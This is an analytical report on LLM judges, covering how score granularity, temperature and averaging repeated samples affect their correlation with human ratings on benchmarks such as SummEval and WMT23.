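# Score granularity in LLM judges and human raters, and the effect of repeated sampling on their agreement

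## What score granularity means for human raters and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score the quality of a text, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's reply. Developers use LLM judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and researchers check the judges by comparing their scores with human ones. The two sets of scores often differ in granularity. A judge that gives one whole number from 1 to 5 has five possible scores, while the average of three people's ratings on the same scale can take thirteen values. Sampling the judge several times and averaging its scores also allows more possible values, and the averages often correlate better with human scores. Researchers offer different explanations for this improvement and disagree about how large it can be.

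### How an LLM judge arrives at a score

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) lists four parts of the usual prompt: a description of the rating task, a definition of the quality to rate with its criteria, the text to rate, and a sentence that asks for the rating. The model's reply contains a number, sometimes with reasons before or after it.

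The same prompt can produce different numbers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one. Temperature is the setting that, in the words of *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), "governs the randomness of the outputs". If a score *s* has probability *p(s)* at temperature 1, then at temperature *T* its probability is

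$$p_T(s) = \frac{p(s)^{1/T}}{\sum_{s'} p(s')^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a judge that answers with only a number assigns a probability of 20% to a score of 3, 50% to 4 and 30% to 5. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a 4 rises to 66%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature falls towards 0. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding, and the score it produces, here a 4, is the greedy score.

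Repeated sampling means asking the judge the same question N times at a temperature above 0 and combining the answers, usually by averaging. As N grows, the average approaches the expected score, which is the mean of the judge's probability distribution. In the example, that is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If the judge puts 40% on 3, 50% on 4 and 10% on 5 for a second summary, the greedy score is also 4, but the expected score is 3.7. Averaging can therefore separate two texts that have the same greedy score. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also describes averaged samples as an approximation to the probability-weighted mean.

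When the judge writes an analysis before its score, sampling varies the analysis as well as the score. Greedy decoding chooses the most likely token at each step, so its score follows from one particular analysis and may not be the most common score among the samples.

Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers either. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gives two reasons for models that run on a provider's servers: the provider processes many users' requests in one batch, and some models use only some of their internal parts for each input, and the parts used can vary from run to run. Most of the variation usually comes from the temperature setting, though. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), summarising earlier test-retest studies, reports that judges repeat their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but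 as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated scorings to the temperature for 11 judges that scored school essays at temperature 0.7.

Averaging repeated scores can rank responses just as well even when the individual scores vary more. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores rose from 0.07 to 0.59 to 1.01, yet the rank correlation between the mean score and the known level of sycophancy stayed near 0.88. The test was small, and the levels of sycophancy may have been easy to rank. But Chiang and Lee found that temperature affected ChatGPT's agreement with human ratings when the prompt allowed only a number, with a much lower correlation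 at 0.3 than at 1.0. When the prompt also asked for an explanation, the correlation was nearly the same at both temperatures.

### Counting the possible scores

The evaluation scale is the range of scores a rater can give in one judgment, such as 1–5 or 0–100. Score granularity is the number of distinct final scores possible after any averaging. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction for both human raters and LLM judges in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (NLG is natural language generation). They write G<sup>h</sup> for the granularity of human scores and G<sup>m</sup> for that of automatic scores, which this report writes as Gh and Gm.

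The count follows from simple arithmetic. Add up N whole-number scores, each between *a* and *b*. The smallest possible sum is N*a* and the largest is N*b*, and every whole number in between is reachable, since one can start with all the scores at *a* and raise them one point at a time. Dividing by N changes the values but not how many there are. The average can therefore take

$$G = N(b-a) + 1$$

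values.

| Evaluation scale | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 41 |
| 1–10 | 10 | 19 | 28 | 91 |
| 0–100 | 101 | 201 | 301 | 1,001 |

Chiang and Lee averaged 20 samples per text, which allows 81 possible scores on a 1–5 scale. Granularity also depends on how the samples are combined. *Rating Roulette* (2025) took a majority vote over three runs. A majority vote always returns a score from the original scale, so a 1–5 scale still has only five possible scores, however many runs there are.

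Two judges can have almost the same granularity and still face different tasks. Averaging ten samples on a 1–5 scale gives 41 possible scores, and averaging four samples on a 1–10 scale gives 37, but the second judge chooses among twice as many levels each time it answers. For this reason, Gao and colleagues treat one model prompted with two scales as two evaluators. They study granularity by holding the scale fixed and changing only the number of samples.

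The formula counts possible scores, which often far outnumber the scores actually used. A judge on a 0–100 scale may mostly use the same few round numbers. The average of ten samples on a 1–5 scale has 41 possible values, but if all ten samples agree at temperature 0, it can only be one of the original five scores.

### Where human scores get their granularity

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński et al., 2020) is the standard test set for judges of summaries. It covers 100 news articles, each summarised by 16 systems, for 1,600 summaries in all. Three experts, who had each written conference papers or a thesis on summarisation, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Averaging the three ratings for each quality gives 13 possible scores, a third of a point apart.

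The three ratings are not fully independent. After a first round, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was only 0.41. The experts then reviewed scores that were far from their colleagues', with the others' scores visible to them, and alpha rose to 0.71.

Five crowd workers also rated every summary. Their averages can take 21 values, so they are finer than the experts' averages, but having more possible scores doesn't show that the scores are good. The correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero, and Fabbri and colleagues used the expert scores to assess automatic metrics.

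Even the experts' 13 values may overstate how many levels of quality the data distinguish. Five combinations of three ratings average 3, including (3, 3, 3) and (1, 3, 5), though the raters disagreed sharply in the second. Hu and colleagues had people compare pairs of SummEval summaries afresh. When the two averages were neighbouring whole numbers, such as 1 and 2, the new judgments matched the old order in 88% of pairs. When one average was a fraction, as with 1 and 4/3, they matched in 42%. Some drop was to be expected because the gap in the second group is a third as wide, but a drop this large casts doubt on whether the fractional averages reflect real differences in quality.

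Translation data get their fineness by another route. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, runs a yearly contest for automatic metrics. For its Chinese–English data, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2023), in *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task*, engaged eight professional translators, and a single translator assessed each segment (roughly a sentence). The translators gave no overall rating. They marked errors under a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which each error carries a penalty:

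- 25 points if the segment is too garbled to count as a translation
- 5 for any other major error
- 1 for a minor error
- 0.1 for a minor error of punctuation
- 0 for a neutral remark, which records only a matter of taste

The segment's score is the sum of its penalties, so 0 is a perfect score. One major error, two minor ones and a misplaced comma add up to 7.1. Since scores run from 0 to 25 and the smallest penalty is 0.1, Gao and colleagues count 251 possible values that a single rater can give a segment in the Chinese–English news data.

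That figure is an upper limit, and probably a loose one. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), who devised the weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, told annotators to mark at most five errors per segment, and the 2023 contest refers to their study for its instructions. With five errors or fewer, there are 56 combinations of the penalties 0.1, 1 and 5. One major error gives the same total as five minor ones, and a garbled segment scores the same as five major errors, so there are 55 distinct totals. A score of 0.6, for instance, is impossible under the cap because it would need six punctuation errors. A judge that averages ten samples on a 1–10 scale has 91 possible values, which is fewer than the official count for human scores but more than the 55 they could reach if the cap applied in 2023.

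In the WebNLG 2020 challenge, systems turned structured data into sentences. Crowd workers used sliders to rate the English outputs for 178 inputs from 0 to 100 on five criteria, including fluency and correctness. Gao and colleagues give these scores a granularity of 401, which is the formula's result for four ratings per text. The organisers collected about three, which would give 301. Before ranking the systems, they also rescaled each worker's ratings by that worker's own mean and standard deviation. The formula can't count the rescaled scores because they no longer fall on an even grid. Both 301 and 401 are well above the granularity a judge gets from ten samples on a 1–5 or 1–10 scale.

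### Measuring how well a judge matches human raters

Checking an automatic evaluator against human scores is called meta-evaluation. It usually relies on a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to 1. Three coefficients are common, and an invented example shows how they differ. Four summaries have average human scores of 2.33, 3, 3.67 and 4.67, and a judge's greedy scores for them are 3, 3, 4 and 4.

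Pearson's *r* measures how closely the paired scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

Here *x* stands for the judge's scores, *y* for the human ones, and the bars mark their means. The example gives *r* = 0.87.

Spearman's *ρ* replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson's *r* on the ranks. Without ties this reduces to

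$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *d* is the difference between a text's two ranks and *n* the number of texts. Texts with equal scores share the average of their ranks, and then the short formula is slightly off: it gives 0.90 for the four summaries, against a correct value of 0.89.

Kendall's *τ*<sub>b</sub> compares texts two at a time:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}$$

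*C* is the number of pairs that the judge and the humans put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. *T*<sub>x</sub> is the number of pairs that only the judge ties (gives the same score), and *T*<sub>y</sub> is the number that only the humans tie. In the example, the judge and the humans put four of the six pairs in the same order and only the judge ties the other two, so *τ*<sub>b</sub> = 4/√(6 × 4) = 0.82, which is below 1 only because of the two ties.

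A researcher must also decide which scores to correlate with which. There are four common groupings, shown here with SummEval's 16 systems and 100 articles:

- Global: correlate all 1,600 judge scores with all 1,600 human scores at once.
- Input-level: correlate the scores of the 16 summaries of one article, do the same for each article, and average the 100 coefficients.
- Item-level: correlate the scores of one system's 100 summaries, do the same for each system, and average the 16 coefficients.
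- System-level: average each system's scores over the 100 articles, then correlate the 16 pairs of averages.

Combining three coefficients with four groupings gives twelve measures, and Gao and colleagues found that no two of them ranked 32 automatic metrics identically on SummEval. System-level grouping affects granularity because it averages each system's scores over 100 summaries. A judge with only five possible scores per summary therefore has 401 possible averages per system.

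None of the twelve measures shows whether the judge's scores are right in absolute terms. Suppose four texts have human scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. All three coefficients equal 1, though the judge is a point too harsh every time. Measures of absolute agreement penalise such an offset. One is the intraclass correlation ICC(A,1), which *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies to two columns of figures, the mean human score and the mean score of a panel of LLM judges:

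$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{texts}}+\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}+\sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

The three terms are the variance between texts, the variance between the raters' average levels, and the remaining variance. The result for the harsh judge is 0.77. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tests the two properties separately. A judge must first reach a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with human scores. A second test, which corrects for chance, then compares the judge's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other.

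Averaging repeated samples cannot remove a constant offset from human scores. In the essay study, changing the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved the judges' average severity by at most 9 points in 1,000, and *LLM Judges as Raters* concludes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". A rise in correlation after averaging is therefore not evidence that the judges' scores have moved closer to human scores.

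### Three explanations for the gain from averaging

In Gao and colleagues' data for GPT-4 Turbo on a 1–5 scale, the global Pearson correlation, averaged over 30 sets of human scores, rose modestly from 0.51 for the greedy score to 0.55 for the mean of ten samples. The two scores differ in temperature, number of samples and number of possible values, so the comparison cannot show which difference caused the rise.

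Gao and colleagues argue that a judge with fewer possible scores than the human raters cannot fully match them, so correlation should rise until the judge has as many possible scores as the raters (Gm = Gh). They make no prediction beyond that point. Another view attributes the gain to reduced noise. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) treats one sample as a noisy draw from the judge's distribution and the mean of several as a steadier estimate of the expected score, regardless of the number of possible scores. A third view is that finer scores add little and may do harm because raters cannot reliably distinguish so many levels. In support of this view, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that human and LLM scores aligned best on a 0 to 5 scale.

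## The view that a judge's scores should be as fine as the human scores

### The argument

Gao and colleagues (NAACL, April 2025) expect correlation to rise until the judge's score granularity, Gm, equals the human raters' granularity, Gh. They reason that a judge with fewer possible scores than the raters cannot express every distinction the raters make. They leave the trend above Gh for future work.

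The argument is plausible because a judge with few possible scores has to give some summaries the same score. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article, which form 120 pairs. A judge with five possible scores has to tie at least 18 of those pairs, even if it spreads its scores as evenly as possible. With 13 possible scores, the minimum is 3. If the experts' average scores differ for two summaries that the judge has to tie, the judge misses that difference, however accurate it is otherwise.

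Gao and colleagues describe repeated sampling as a way to simulate several raters. When the judge and the people use the same scale, their average scores have the same granularity exactly when the number of samples equals the number of raters. Three samples on a 1–5 scale match SummEval's three experts, and five samples match its five crowd workers. The analogy is loose because samples from one model share its biases, while experts bring different knowledge and tastes to a summary.

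Finer scores can help only if the judge's probabilities contain distinctions that a single score loses. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two responses can have the same most likely score but different expected scores. The proof doesn't show that this difference reflects quality, and an expected score can lose distinctions too. A judge certain of a 3 and a judge split evenly between 1 and 5 both have an expected score of 3.

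Single scores hide many differences between responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7 and found that they crowded near the top of the scale. It also checked whether judges gave the higher rating to whichever of two responses GPT-4 preferred. Agreement reached 92.6% and 85.9% in two of the comparisons when a tie counted as correct, but it was much lower when the preferred response had to score strictly higher. GPT-4 supplied the preferences, so these results don't measure how much single ratings reduce agreement with people.

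*RPC-Bench* (2026) tests how well models answer questions about research papers. With GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 as judges, decimal scores aligned better with human assessments than whole-number scores, which were more clustered. This is some of the best evidence for the argument, because the comparison changed the form of the score and not the number of samples, so averaging out random variation cannot explain the improvement. But asking for decimals also changes the judge's task, and the new prompt may have affected the scores in ways other than allowing more values.

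### How much correlation a coarse scale can cost

A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose a judge has an underlying score *X* for each text on a continuous scale and reports only *f(X)*, the number of the category that *X* falls into. Suppose also that human scores *Z* follow *X* in a straight line, apart from errors that average zero at every value of *X*. Those errors don't affect the covariance between *f(X)* and *Z*, so

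$$\mathrm{corr}(f(X),Z)=\mathrm{corr}(X,Z)\times\mathrm{corr}(f(X),X)$$

Here corr(*X*, *Z*) is the correlation the judge would reach without categories, and corr(*f(X)*, *X*) is the fraction of it that survives. If the underlying scores are spread evenly over the scale and the *k* categories are equally wide, the variance inside the categories is 1/*k*² of the total. The surviving fraction is then

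$$\mathrm{corr}(f(X),X)=\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{k^2}}$$

| Categories used equally often | Fraction of correlation kept | Result if the correlation would otherwise be 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.866 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.943 | 0.519 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.539 |
| 9 | 0.994 | 0.547 |
| 13 | 0.997 | 0.548 |

Moving from 5 categories to 13 adds less than 0.01 to the correlation in this example. Gao and colleagues measured a much larger rise, about 0.04, from GPT-4 Turbo's greedy scores to its ten-sample averages on the 1–5 scale. Coarse scores could explain a rise that large only if the judge rarely used some of its five scores. For example, a judge that gives almost every text a 4 or a 5 loses about as much correlation as one with two categories.

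The formula does not depend on the number of human score categories. Putting human scores into categories also lowers the correlation somewhat, but at moderate correlations this acts roughly as a separate factor. Adding categories to the judge's scale should therefore keep raising the correlation by smaller and smaller amounts, and this pattern should not change when Gm passes Gh.

A threshold at Gm = Gh makes sense only for a judge that agrees with people almost perfectly. If *X* and *Z* were identical before being divided into categories, a judge using the humans' 13 categories would produce scores that correlate perfectly with theirs, while a judge using a continuous scale would reach a correlation of only 0.997. At correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, there is little reason to expect such a threshold.

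### The sampling experiment

To see how granularity affects correlation, Gao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as judges. Each model scored the SummEval summaries and the Chinese–English news translations from WMT23, which cover 376 inputs and 16 systems. The judges used a 1–5 scale and a 1–10 scale at a temperature of 1, and the researchers averaged the scores from between one and ten samples. For each sample, the prompt asked for a concise analysis followed by a rating.

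They had planned to include open models such as Llama 3, but these often failed to follow the rating instructions. They also left out models trained as judges, because a prompt could not make them switch to a different scale.

Gao and colleagues plotted all 12 correlation measures against Gm for each combination of model, scale and dataset, which gives 144 curves. The six measures that use system-level grouping or Kendall's *τ* hardly changed as Gm grew. The other six, Pearson's *r* and Spearman's *ρ* with global, input-level or item-level grouping, kept rising. The pattern was broadly similar across models, scales and datasets. They describe the rise as continuous and mention no bend or levelling-off at Gm = Gh.

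Gao and colleagues designed the experiment to compare correlation measures. They assumed that agreement should rise up to the threshold and checked which measures showed the rise. Half of them, the system-level measures and Kendall's *τ*, stayed flat, and the researchers concluded that these measures had not behaved as expected. But the flat curves could equally mean that the expectation was wrong.

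In the same study, Gao and colleagues also tested how reliably each of the 12 measures could tell two evaluators apart, and how similarly it ranked 32 evaluators on two random halves of the inputs. Kendall's *τ* with system-level grouping came last on the first test and second to last on the second, so its flat curve is weak evidence against the argument. Kendall's *τ* with global grouping came third and fourth, so general unreliability cannot explain why its curve stayed flat.

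The flat curve for Kendall's *τ* is more puzzling when compared with an ideal case. Suppose a judge always rounded the experts' average to the nearest whole number and the 13 averages were equally common. Its Pearson correlation with the experts would be 0.98, but its Kendall correlation would be only 0.93. Extra score values should therefore raise Kendall's *τ* more than Pearson's correlation, at least for a nearly perfect judge, though the way *τ* treats ties changes this comparison for less accurate judges.

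### Where the threshold falls in the data

The granularity of the human scores, Gh, is 13 for SummEval and, by Gao and colleagues' count, 251 for WMT23. Comparing these values with the judge's granularity at each number of samples shows how much of the experiment tests the prediction.

| Human scores | Judge's scale | Gm below Gh | Gm equal to Gh | Gm above Gh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (Gh = 13) | 1–5 | N = 1–2 | N = 3 | N = 4–10 |
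| SummEval (Gh = 13) | 1–10 | N = 1 | none | N = 2–10 |
| WMT23 (Gh = 251) | 1–5 | N = 1–10 | none | none |
| WMT23 (Gh = 251) | 1–10 | N = 1–10 | none | none |

Of the 40 settings for each model, 23 lie below the threshold, 16 lie above it and one lies exactly on it. All 16 settings above it are among the 20 on SummEval. In these, the judge has more possible scores than the experts, and Gao and colleagues make no prediction. Their argument covers only two steps of the SummEval curves, from one sample to two and from two to three on the 1–5 scale. On the 1–10 scale, a second sample takes the judge from 10 possible scores to 19, past the threshold.

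A rise over those first steps is weak evidence for the argument, because averaging also reduces random error most over the first few samples. The argument is consistent with the continued rise after the third sample but can't explain it.

On WMT23 every setting lies below the threshold, so Gao and colleagues would expect a rise all the way to ten samples. So would anyone who thought that more samples simply help. Testing the prediction would require extending the curves to the threshold to see whether anything changes there, which would take 63 samples on the 1–5 scale or 28 on the 1–10 scale.

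On a third scale, 0–100, the judge would have passed 251 possible averages much sooner, at the third sample, because two samples allow 201 averages and three allow 301. Gao and colleagues had already collected ten samples per text on this scale for other parts of the study, but they left it out of the sampling experiment.

The figure of 251 may also be far too high. If the five-error cap applied and left only 55 possible values, a judge on the 1–10 scale would match that number with six samples and exceed it at its last four settings. On the 1–5 scale, the judge would still have fewer possible values at all ten settings.

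Researchers could test the prediction more directly by moving the threshold while keeping the summaries and the judge the same. SummEval's human scores have 5 possible values with one expert, 9 with two and 13 with three. If matching Gh matters, the agreement curve for a judge on the 1–5 scale should change direction at one sample with one expert, two samples with two and three samples with three. If the curve rises in the same way for all three sets of human scores, that would be evidence against a threshold.

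### Possible scores and scores in use

The argument is about the distinctions that raters actually make, and the proportion of tied pairs reflects these better than Gh does. If *k* scores are equally common, two texts picked at random have the same score with probability 1/*k*. Dividing 1 by the observed proportion of ties therefore gives the number of equally common scores that would produce as many ties. The table gives this number for each tie rate that Gao and colleagues report for the human scores.

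| Human scores | Gh | Tied pairs | Equally common scores with the same tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, coherence | 13 | 10% | 10.0 |
| SummEval, relevance | 13 | 13% | 7.7 |
| SummEval, fluency | 13 | 53% | 1.9 |
| SummEval, consistency | 13 | 67% | 1.5 |
| WMT23, overall quality | 251 | 11% | 9.1 |

The translation scores have 19 times as many possible values as the coherence scores, but they tie slightly more often. If the tie rate is the measure, a judge needs no more values to match the translators than to match the summarisation experts, although the official thresholds are 251 values for translation and 13 for coherence.

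The four SummEval qualities also differ greatly in how much the experts' scores vary. Hu and colleagues report that all three experts gave 1,306 of the 1,600 summaries the top score for consistency, so in most pairs of summaries the experts made no distinction in consistency that a judge with five scores could miss. If having too few scores limited judges, extra samples should help much more with coherence and relevance than with consistency and fluency.

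Judges leave scores unused too. Across Gao and colleagues' 30 sets of human scores, people tied an average of 21% of pairs. On the 1–5 scale, GPT-4 Turbo tied 45% of pairs with greedy scores and 18% with ten-sample averages. Averaging ten samples allows 41 possible scores, three times as many as SummEval's experts have, but the judge needed about ten samples to tie as rarely as people do.

This suggests a better version of the argument, in which a judge should make about as many distinctions in practice as the human raters do. This version is consistent with the correlation on SummEval continuing to rise well past three samples. But its prediction is less precise, because the point where the two tie rates meet depends on the judge, the quality it rates and the texts, so it can't be calculated from the scale and the number of samples alone.

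### The simulation

Gao and colleagues added a simulation because real datasets are limited in size and let researchers vary only some of the conditions. They estimated its settings from GPT-4 Turbo's scores and the human scores, after converting both to a scale from 0 to 1. The simulation has five steps:

1. For each of 16 systems, draw an average judge score and an average human score. The two come from a bivariate normal distribution, a pair of bell curves with a fixed correlation. The means are 0.47 for the judge and 0.65 for people, the standard deviations are 0.16 and 0.14, and the correlation is 0.92.
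2. For each system, draw the correlation between judge and human scores for its individual texts. This comes from a truncated bell curve centred on 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.14.
3. For each system, draw scores for 100 texts from another bivariate normal distribution, using the averages and the correlation from the first two steps and the same standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.14. This gives 1,600 pairs of continuous scores.
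4. Draw Gm − 1 cut points at random for the judge and Gh − 1 for people, and replace each score with the number of the interval it falls into.
5. Calculate the 12 correlation measures. Repeat the process with 100 sets of cut points for each of 100 sets of scores, and average the results.

They set Gh to 13 and varied Gm from 2 to 15, then set Gh to 250 and varied Gm from 5 to 100. The results broadly agreed with the real data. System-level measures and Kendall's *τ* changed least, while the other measures rose as Gm increased.

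The simulation has no repeated sampling. Each text has one fixed judge score, and a higher Gm only records that score more precisely, so any rise in correlation must come from granularity. The experiment with real judges could not separate the effect of granularity from that of averaging, so the simulation is Gao and colleagues' clearest evidence that coarse scores alone can lower a correlation. But it assumes that every text has a precise underlying score, and part of the dispute is whether real judges have such scores.

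Adding score categories can bring the global Pearson correlation closer to the level set by the first three steps, but not above it. The simulated scores vary as much between systems as within them, so the correlation before step 4 is about midway between 0.92 and 0.35, or 0.64.

The choice of cut points probably makes granularity seem to matter more than it would on an evenly used scale. Random cut points sometimes fall close together and leave a category almost empty, so five random categories separate texts less well than five even ones. All the cut points also lie within 0.16 of the judge's overall mean, or 0.14 of the human mean. Scores vary between systems as well as within them, so about 48% fall outside that range and end up in the top or bottom category, however many categories there are.

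The simulation provides little evidence about what happens above the threshold. When Gh is 13, only the Gm values 14 and 15 lie above it, and when Gh is 250, none do. The simulation's scores also nearly satisfy the straight-line assumption behind the formula for coarse scales, and that formula predicts a smooth rise with no bend at Gm = Gh. A rise in the simulation therefore supports the claim that coarse scores lower correlation, but not the idea that the human number of scores is a natural target.

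### Later evidence

Hu and colleagues, including all four researchers who made the original argument, raised the doubts about SummEval's fractional averages. They compared summaries with unanimous ratings, such as (3, 3, 3), with summaries on which one expert differed by a point, such as (3, 3, 4). They sampled only 50 for each group, so the 42% agreement is not clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing.

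If the fractional averages add no real levels, the human scores on SummEval effectively have closer to 5 levels than 13. A judge on the 1–5 scale already has five possible scores with a single sample, so by this argument, further samples should bring no gain, yet the correlation did rise. Either the gain has another cause, or it comes from judges that use too few of their five scores. However, Hu and colleagues tested only averages a third of a point apart, and larger fractional differences may well reflect quality.

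The same study includes a test that doesn't depend on human averages. The researchers had a model insert errors into a good summary one at a time, producing 16 summaries in a known order of quality. They then checked how often a judge scored the better of two neighbouring summaries higher. GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 67%. Each score was the average of ten samples on a 1–10 scale, which allows 91 possible values for 16 levels of quality, so a shortage of possible scores cannot explain the errors. Scales wider than 1–10 gave similar results. Hu and colleagues used ten samples throughout, so their results don't show whether anything changes when the judge's granularity first reaches the number of quality levels.

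Gao and colleagues tested judges from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may respond differently. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) varied the width, granularity and starting point of the scale across a range of judges and benchmarks. Scale design affected the scores throughout, but stronger and larger models generally separated good responses from bad ones better and were less sensitive to changes of scale. Extra values may therefore help current judges less than they helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the improvement from decimal scores with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 suggests that they still help.

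The choice of human raters can matter far more than how finely they score. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores with those of both groups of raters in SummEval. The correlations were between 0.43 and 0.61 with the three experts, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the five crowd workers. Random error in the crowd workers' ratings does not explain the gap, since their averages were reliable, and scaling the judge up 64-fold did not close it. Averaging five samples from the judge on a 1–5 scale would make its scores as fine as the crowd workers' averages, but it would still rank the summaries by something other than what the crowd workers valued.

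## The view that repeated sampling works by averaging out the judge's noise

### One score as a random draw

A single sampled score is the judge's expected score plus a random error that averages zero over many samples. Taking the mean of several scores partly cancels these errors, which can raise the judge's correlation with human scores. This effect is unrelated to the number of possible scores.

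The two summaries in the earlier example share a greedy score of 4 but have expected scores of 4.1 and 3.7. If the judge scores each summary once, the first scores higher 47% of the time, ties 36% of the time and scores lower 17% of the time. If we average ten scores for each summary, the first scores higher about 88% of the time and lower about 7% of the time. Averages can take more values than single scores, which helps to break ties, but reversals become less common because the random error is smaller.

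### How the correlation grows with the number of samples

Let *E* be a text's expected score and *e* the random error in one sample, so that the sampled score is *E* + *e*. The variance of *E* across texts is σ<sub>E</sub>², and the average variance of the error is σ<sub>e</sub>². The reliability of one sample is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between texts:

$$R=\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

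*R* is also the correlation to expect between two separate runs of the judge on the same texts.

The mean of N independent samples has an error variance of σ<sub>e</sub>²/N. The errors come from random draws that have nothing to do with the human scores *H*, so averaging leaves the covariance between judge and human scores unchanged. It only reduces the variance of the judge's scores, which is in the denominator of Pearson's *r*:

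$$r(N)=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(E,H)}{\sigma_H\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_e^2/N}}=r(\text{limit})\times\sqrt{\frac{NR}{1+(N-1)R}}$$

Here *r*(limit) is the correlation between the expected scores and the human scores. The fraction under the last root is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is made longer. With *R* = 0.6 and *r*(limit) = 0.60, it gives these values:

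| Samples averaged | Reliability of the mean | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.59 |

The second and third samples together add 0.08, and the next seven add only 0.04. The curve has no bend at Gm = Gh, because Gh does not appear in the formula.

Averaging more human raters removes some of their random error, which raises only *r*(limit) and so multiplies the whole curve by a constant factor. If noise explains the gain, ten samples should therefore improve on one by the same percentage whether SummEval's human scores come from one, two or three experts, with no change of direction at Gh.

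For Pearson's *r* over all texts at once, the formula is close to a mathematical identity. Apart from chance variation in a finite dataset, it holds for any scale if the samples are independent. It therefore accounts for the whole expected rise from one random sample to ten, with no separate effect of granularity. But the noise in the formula includes some effects of a coarse scale. For example, a judge with an expected score of 3.5 has to vary its answers if it can give only whole numbers, but might answer 3.5 every time on a finer scale.

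To check the formula, a researcher can estimate *R* and the single-sample correlation from just two runs, then use them to predict the rest of the curve. Averaging can multiply the single-sample correlation by at most 1/√*R*, a gain of 29% when *R* is 0.6 but only 5% when *R* is 0.9.

The ceiling exists because averaging removes only the errors that differ from sample to sample. If a judge overrates long summaries every time, the error is part of its expected score, so it lowers *r*(limit) and would remain even after averaging a thousand samples.

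### From token probabilities to repeated samples

The best-known early use of expected scores was meant to produce finer, more varied scores rather than to average out noise. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) noticed that judges often gave most texts the same score, such as 3 on a 1–5 scale, and usually answered in whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. They therefore calculated the expected score from the model's probabilities.

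G-Eval read the probability of each score directly from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities at the time, so G-Eval estimated them by sampling it 20 times at a temperature of 1, with no restriction on which tokens could be chosen. Weighting each score by how often it occurs in the 20 samples is the same as averaging the 20 scores.

On SummEval, weighting raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4, although Kendall's *τ* fell for GPT-4. Noise reduction does not easily explain the GPT-3.5 gain, because Liu and colleagues ran that model at temperature 0, which left little or no sampling noise in its unweighted scores. The gain came from replacing the most likely score with the expected score. The GPT-4 gain is weak evidence, because Chiang and Lee got quite different correlations when they reran the released code on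 the released GPT-4 responses.

Token probabilities can replace repeated sampling only when the judge answers with a score alone. If it writes an analysis *A* first, the variance of its score *S* has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(S\mid A)]+\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[S\mid A])$$

The first term is the variation in the score when the analysis is fixed, and the second is the variation from one analysis to another. Using the probabilities of the score tokens removes only the first. Reducing the second requires sampling new analyses. This applies to Gao and colleagues' experiment, in which the judges wrote an analysis before every rating.

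Chiang and Lee used the same settings as Liu and colleagues, but cut the number of samples to five when testing other temperatures and prompts, because they had found the results quite robust with five or more. The formula gives a similar result. With *R* = 0.6, going from five samples to 20 adds less than 0.03 to a correlation of 0.56.

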